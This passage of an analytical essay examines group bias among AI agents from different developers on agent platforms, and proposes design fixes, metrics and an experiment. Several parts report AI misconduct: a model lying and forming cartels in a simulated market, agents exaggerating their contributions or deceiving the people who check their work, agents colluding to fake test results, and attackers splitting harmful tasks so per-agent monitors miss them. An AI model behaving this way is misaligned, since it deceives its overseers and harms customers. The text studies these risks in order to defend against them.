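Under A2A, the side that wants a task done chooses its partner, using an address it already knows, a registry search or a preset list. Jimenez and colleagues describe two common arrangements that could produce something like a bloc without any bias. An application may come with a set of agents that its provider selected, or several organisations may share a directory that lists only their own members.

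An operator could reserve a tenth of low-stakes jobs for partners drawn at random from all qualified agents. Since the evidence on mixing is so inconsistent, the best reason to do this is to gather information. Random draws let the operator measure failure rates without distortion from anyone's preferences about partners. If random partners fail 10 percentage points more often than chosen ones, the failure rate across all low-stakes jobs rises by only one point.

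Forcing a high out-group interaction rate costs more and may be impossible. Suppose every agent has the same number of meetings and one developer supplies a share *s* of the agents. Even if everyone else met only that developer's agents, those agents could have at most

(1 − *s*)/*s*

of their meetings with outsiders. At a share of 60 percent, the limit is two-thirds. The rate of about 80 percent that kept prejudice low in Whitaker and colleagues' simulation is out of reach for any developer with more than about 56 percent of the agents.

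Random assignment backfires if the meetings go badly, because it creates grievances that agents would otherwise have avoided. It is safest for jobs where failure does little harm and the platform records which agent failed and why.

### Tasks that need both sides to succeed

Robbers Cave and the cricket trial suggest that groups get on better when they need each other to succeed. A rule that pays agents only if both sides finish their part would apply this directly, but it would also make each agent's income depend on its partner.

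Suppose an agent finishes its part 90 percent of the time and earns 100 points when it does, for an average of 90. If payment also requires an equally reliable partner to finish, both succeed only 81 percent of the time, so the operator has to raise the payment to 111 points to keep the average at 90. If the partner finishes only 60 percent of the time, the agent's average at that payment falls to 60. Reliable agents then have a good reason to refuse partners that run on weaker models, which could divide the platform by developer.

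A smaller joint bonus avoids most of this. If the agent earns 80 points for finishing its own part and about 22 more when both finish, it still averages 90 points with a reliable partner and 84 with the weaker one. In the cricket trial, contact helped about as much when players earned money for their own performance, so the bonus may not need to be large.

Joint rewards also give both sides a reason to fool whoever checks the work, so the checker should be the customer or someone else who does not share the reward. Anderson warns that training agents with rewards split by contribution invites them to exaggerate what they did and to obscure it so that others cannot take the credit. Purely competitive training can be worse. After Anthropic trained Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated market. This stopped when Anthropic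 left that training out of a later model.

### When agents see the developer's name

Visible group labels bias many models, especially when the agent loses nothing by showing favouritism. An operator could therefore hide developers' names at least until an agent has chosen its partner and agreed on terms.

The Agentic AI Foundation warns in a guide that an agent card goes into the model's context, the text given to the model before it acts, and that clients should treat the card as untrusted. This suggests a fix that needs no change to the protocol. Ordinary software can check the card's signature, which has to happen first because the signature covers the full card. It can then remove the provider's name and give the model only the skills, the price and a note that the identity is genuine. The name stays available to the principal and to auditors.

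Hiding the name also hides useful information, since copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways. The software could replace the name with a number, such as the failure rate of that exact model version on this kind of job. Nobody has tested whether agents use such a number more fairly than a name.

Agents may still guess another agent's developer from a web address or writing style. Even wrong guesses could divide them, since agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' study formed clusters around false names. Adding a safety label would probably not help much. Soffer and colleagues found that labelling peers as safety-aligned changed how readily models went along with them, but models still treated their own group's answers differently from another group's.

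### Whether records attach to the agent or the group

ERC-8004 attaches feedback to individual agents, an approach that most of the evidence on bias favours. But its first months show how badly open records can work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains up to May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
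|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but one person can pose as many reviewers. For a few cents, a developer's supporters could also post bad reviews of a rival's agents, so the records could be used in the kind of conflict they are supposed to prevent. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that someone else earned.

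Xiong and colleagues found that feedback was rarely tied to a deal that anyone could verify. A platform operator can log each deal itself instead of relying on reviews. Making these records portable between platforms is harder, because each operator has to trust the others' logs.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, its model version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. With that information, others could combine the agent's own record with that of its model:

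expected failure rate = (*w* × *m* + *f*)/(*w* + *n*)

Here *m* is the failure rate of the model version, *n* is the number of deals the agent has made, *f* is how many of them failed, and *w* is the number of deals the model's record counts for. If *m* is 20 percent and *w* is 10, a new agent starts at 20 percent. After 90 deals with nine failures, its rate is 11 percent, and its own record matters far more than its model's. The more alike the copies of a model are, the larger *w* should be.

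Records of individual agents can also miss misconduct by a group. Anderson cites research in which monitoring each agent separately failed when attackers split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Every agent involved could keep a clean record, so operators also need to look at what all of a principal's agents do together.

### Who punishes misconduct and who pays

Fearon and Laitin's model and Greif's work on medieval towns both suggest that groups should deal with their own offenders, but a platform with good records can deal first with the individual agent and its principal. Existing standards offer little help with penalties. For example, Ethereum's standard for agents uses validators to check agents' work but leaves it to other systems to punish dishonest ones.

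An operator could find out who was at fault by rerunning the job in two versions, one with the same model and neutral instructions, and one with a different model and the original instructions. If only the first version goes wrong, the developer should pay, and if only the second does, the principal should. If both go wrong, the task itself may be the problem. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so the operator would need to run each version many times.

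Deposits would ensure that there is money to pay penalties. If an agent gains *g* by cheating and the platform catches it with probability *p*, a deposit deters cheating only if it exceeds *g*/*p*. For a gain of 100 points and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed 400 points. A large company can more easily afford such deposits on a thousand open deals than a small one can, so deposits may push out small developers.

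Fines also give rivals a reason to make false complaints, which the operator can discourage by charging for any that prove baseless. The company that runs a platform may sell its own agents there, so no company should rule on a dispute that involves its agents or those of a direct competitor. Developers may also respond to fines by training their models against whatever the platform detects. Anderson points out that models under this kind of pressure can learn to misbehave more subtly.

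### What agents see of earlier cooperation

Since agents copy how they have seen groups treat each other, an operator could show newcomers examples of agents from different developers working well together. The examples should be real and include some failures. Otherwise, newcomers will trust too easily, and the first cheat they meet will exploit this.

Even a fairly chosen sample of past deals can mislead newcomers. Suppose 5 percent of deals between developers fail, and each newcomer sees 20 deals drawn at random. About 7.5 percent of newcomers will see three or more failures, which makes agents from other developers look at least three times as unreliable as they are. Showing everyone the same platform-wide total, such as "95 percent of last month's 40,000 deals succeeded", would be better.

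This backfires when the true figures are bad, because newcomers who see a high refusal rate learn that refusing outsiders is normal. The operator should therefore start joint jobs in the first days of a platform, before there is any favouritism to copy. Agents can also copy misconduct. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried on because others were doing it, so a log of completed jobs that customers have accepted is safer than a feed of agents' messages.

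### Names disclosed only in a dispute

Hiding developers' names removes a trigger for bias but makes developers harder to hold responsible. Customers cannot avoid a developer whose agents cheat, and the developer has less reputation to lose. One answer is to verify each developer's name at the start and reveal it only if something goes wrong.

Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, proposed a way to hide parts of an agent card that could serve this purpose. It works roughly like this:

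1. A registry joins the provider's name to a long random number and turns the result into a short code. Anyone with the name and number can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from it.
2. The registry signs a card that contains the code but not the name.
3. The agent uses this card in its dealings.
4. If somebody later reveals the name and number, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the name has not changed.

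The random number matters because there are only a few major developers. Without it, an agent could compute the code for each and see which matched.

The two engineers, both at Cisco, wanted to protect agents' privacy, so an operator would have to adapt their method to hide developers. They hide the provider field, but the provider may not be the model's developer, so the card would need another hidden field for the model. Their example leaves the agent's name, description and web address visible, and any of these could reveal the developer. An agent that has cheated would refuse to reveal its name, so the registry would have to keep a copy for the people who settle disputes.

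Agents could also be misled if they saw developers' names only in connection with misconduct. Suppose one developer's agents make 9,000 deals and another's make 1,000, and 1 percent of both end in a dispute. Agents would read about the first developer in 90 disputes and the second in 10, and might conclude that the first is much worse. The dispute panel should therefore learn the developer's name, but the agent that complained should not. The operator can then publish each developer's failure rate across all its deals, for people rather than agents to read.

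This arrangement keeps most of the accountability and exposes agents to very few labels. But it depends on a registry that everyone trusts, and Jimenez and colleagues found that the field has not yet agreed on how to establish that trust.

### What to measure

An operator needs to know which agents help which others, because the total amount of help can stay the same while groups help each other less. The table shows invented figures for how often agents from three developers accept identical requests from each other.

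| Agents asked | Request from A | Request from B | Request from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agents | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| B's agents | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| C's agents | 70% | 70% | 70% |

C's agents are probably as biased as the others, even though they look perfectly fair. A's and B's agents both accept 20 points fewer requests from C than from other outside groups. If C's agents judged C the same way, they would accept 50 percent of requests from their own group, but they accept 70 percent. So every group appears to favour itself by 20 points and mark C down by 20.

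The operator should check separately how agents treat newcomers, because agents that get along with familiar agents from another developer may not get along with new ones from that developer.

Agents can also refuse less openly, by replying slowly or offering worse prices, so the operator should compare the terms of deals as well as their number. To detect hostility and blocs, it should also count acts of deliberate damage and check whether most of a group's members keep refusing outsiders with good records.

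### How to tell justified distrust from bias

If everyone marks C down, C's model may be unreliable, or all the agents may have picked up the same prejudice. The randomly assigned jobs can help settle this if the people who check the work don't know which developer's agent did it. If C's agents fail no more often than the others, the distrust is unjustified.

The operator can also test the effect of the developer's name by sending the same request, with the same record, under two developers' names. Soffer and colleagues did something similar when they swapped their two colour labels. The results barely changed, which showed that neither colour mattered in itself. With real developers, a difference would show that the name matters, but this is not always bias, because an agent that knows nothing else about a stranger is right to consider how often the stranger's model fails.

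Justified distrust should shrink as the individual agent's record grows. Suppose two models have failure rates of 5 and 20 percent, and a model's record counts for ten deals, as before. Two newcomers, one running on each model, then differ by 15 percentage points in expected failure rate. Once each has made 90 deals with nine failures, the formula gives 9.5 and 11 percent, a difference of 1.5 points. If other agents still refuse the second one far more often, its model's record cannot justify the refusals.

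This test can be unfair to agents when a model has just changed or when the stakes are much higher than in past deals, because old records are then less useful for predicting what will happen next. The operator should therefore run it on ordinary jobs with current model versions.

### An experiment with eight conditions

An experiment could test the four positions against each other by switching three rules on or off, in all eight combinations. Each market would have 30 agents, ten from each of three developers, and would run for 60 rounds. The program would pair agents at random, so about 69 percent of meetings in every condition would be between agents from different developers. At each meeting, an agent could give up 1 point to give its partner 3, do nothing, or give up 1 point to take 3 from its partner. The last option is meant to detect hostility.

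- Shared goals. When this is on, agents from different developers also do joint jobs that pay a bonus if both finish. When it is off, they do the same work together for the same average pay, but each earns only for its own part.
- Visible names. Agents either see each partner's developer or see only a lasting individual code.
- Portable records. Agents either see how each partner behaved in its last 20 meetings or know only what they remember themselves.

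Some models look fair only because they have never encountered favouritism. In every condition, two of each developer's agents should therefore follow a script that has them help only their own group for the first five rounds. Once during the run, pairs of agents would also get a chance to fake a test result together for extra points, along with a way to report the offer to a person.

After 60 rounds, the joint jobs end and the agents meet newcomers from all three developers. Names are now visible in every condition, so this stage tests whether any improvement extends to strangers from the same groups.

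| Position | Shared goals | Visible names | Portable records | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly contact | Less bias, even towards newcomers later | Supporters disagree: names either keep groups apart or help goodwill spread | Little difference | Shared goals on |
| Who meets and who learns from whom | Little lasting difference | More refusals, but mainly without records | Far fewer refusals | Records on, names hidden |
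| Incentives first | Much less hostility, which returns when the joint jobs end | Helpful with records, because developers then have a reputation to protect | Less cheating | All three on |
| Limiting ties | Less bias but more joint cheating | Less joint cheating, because agents keep their distance | No clear prediction | Shared goals off, names on |

To decide whether to show developers' names, an operator can compare bias with names visible and with names hidden, keeping records on in both cases. If bias is equally low in both, the operator can show names and keep developers publicly accountable. If visible names still cause bias despite good records, the case for disclosing them only in disputes is much stronger.

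With ten markets per condition, the experiment would produce 144,000 decisions but only 80 independent observations, one per market. Each rule would be present in 40 markets and absent from 40, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, measured across markets, four times out of five. An interaction, where one rule changes the effect of another, would have to be about twice as large to be detected as often. Detecting effects half as large would require 320 markets.

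The experiment would test only the part of the second position that concerns reputation, because agents meet outsiders equally often in all eight conditions and cannot copy each other's strategies. It would also leave out much of the case for making groups answer for their members, because nobody pays a developer's fines. The results would apply only to the model versions tested, so an operator would have to repeat at least the most important comparisons when a developer releases a new version.
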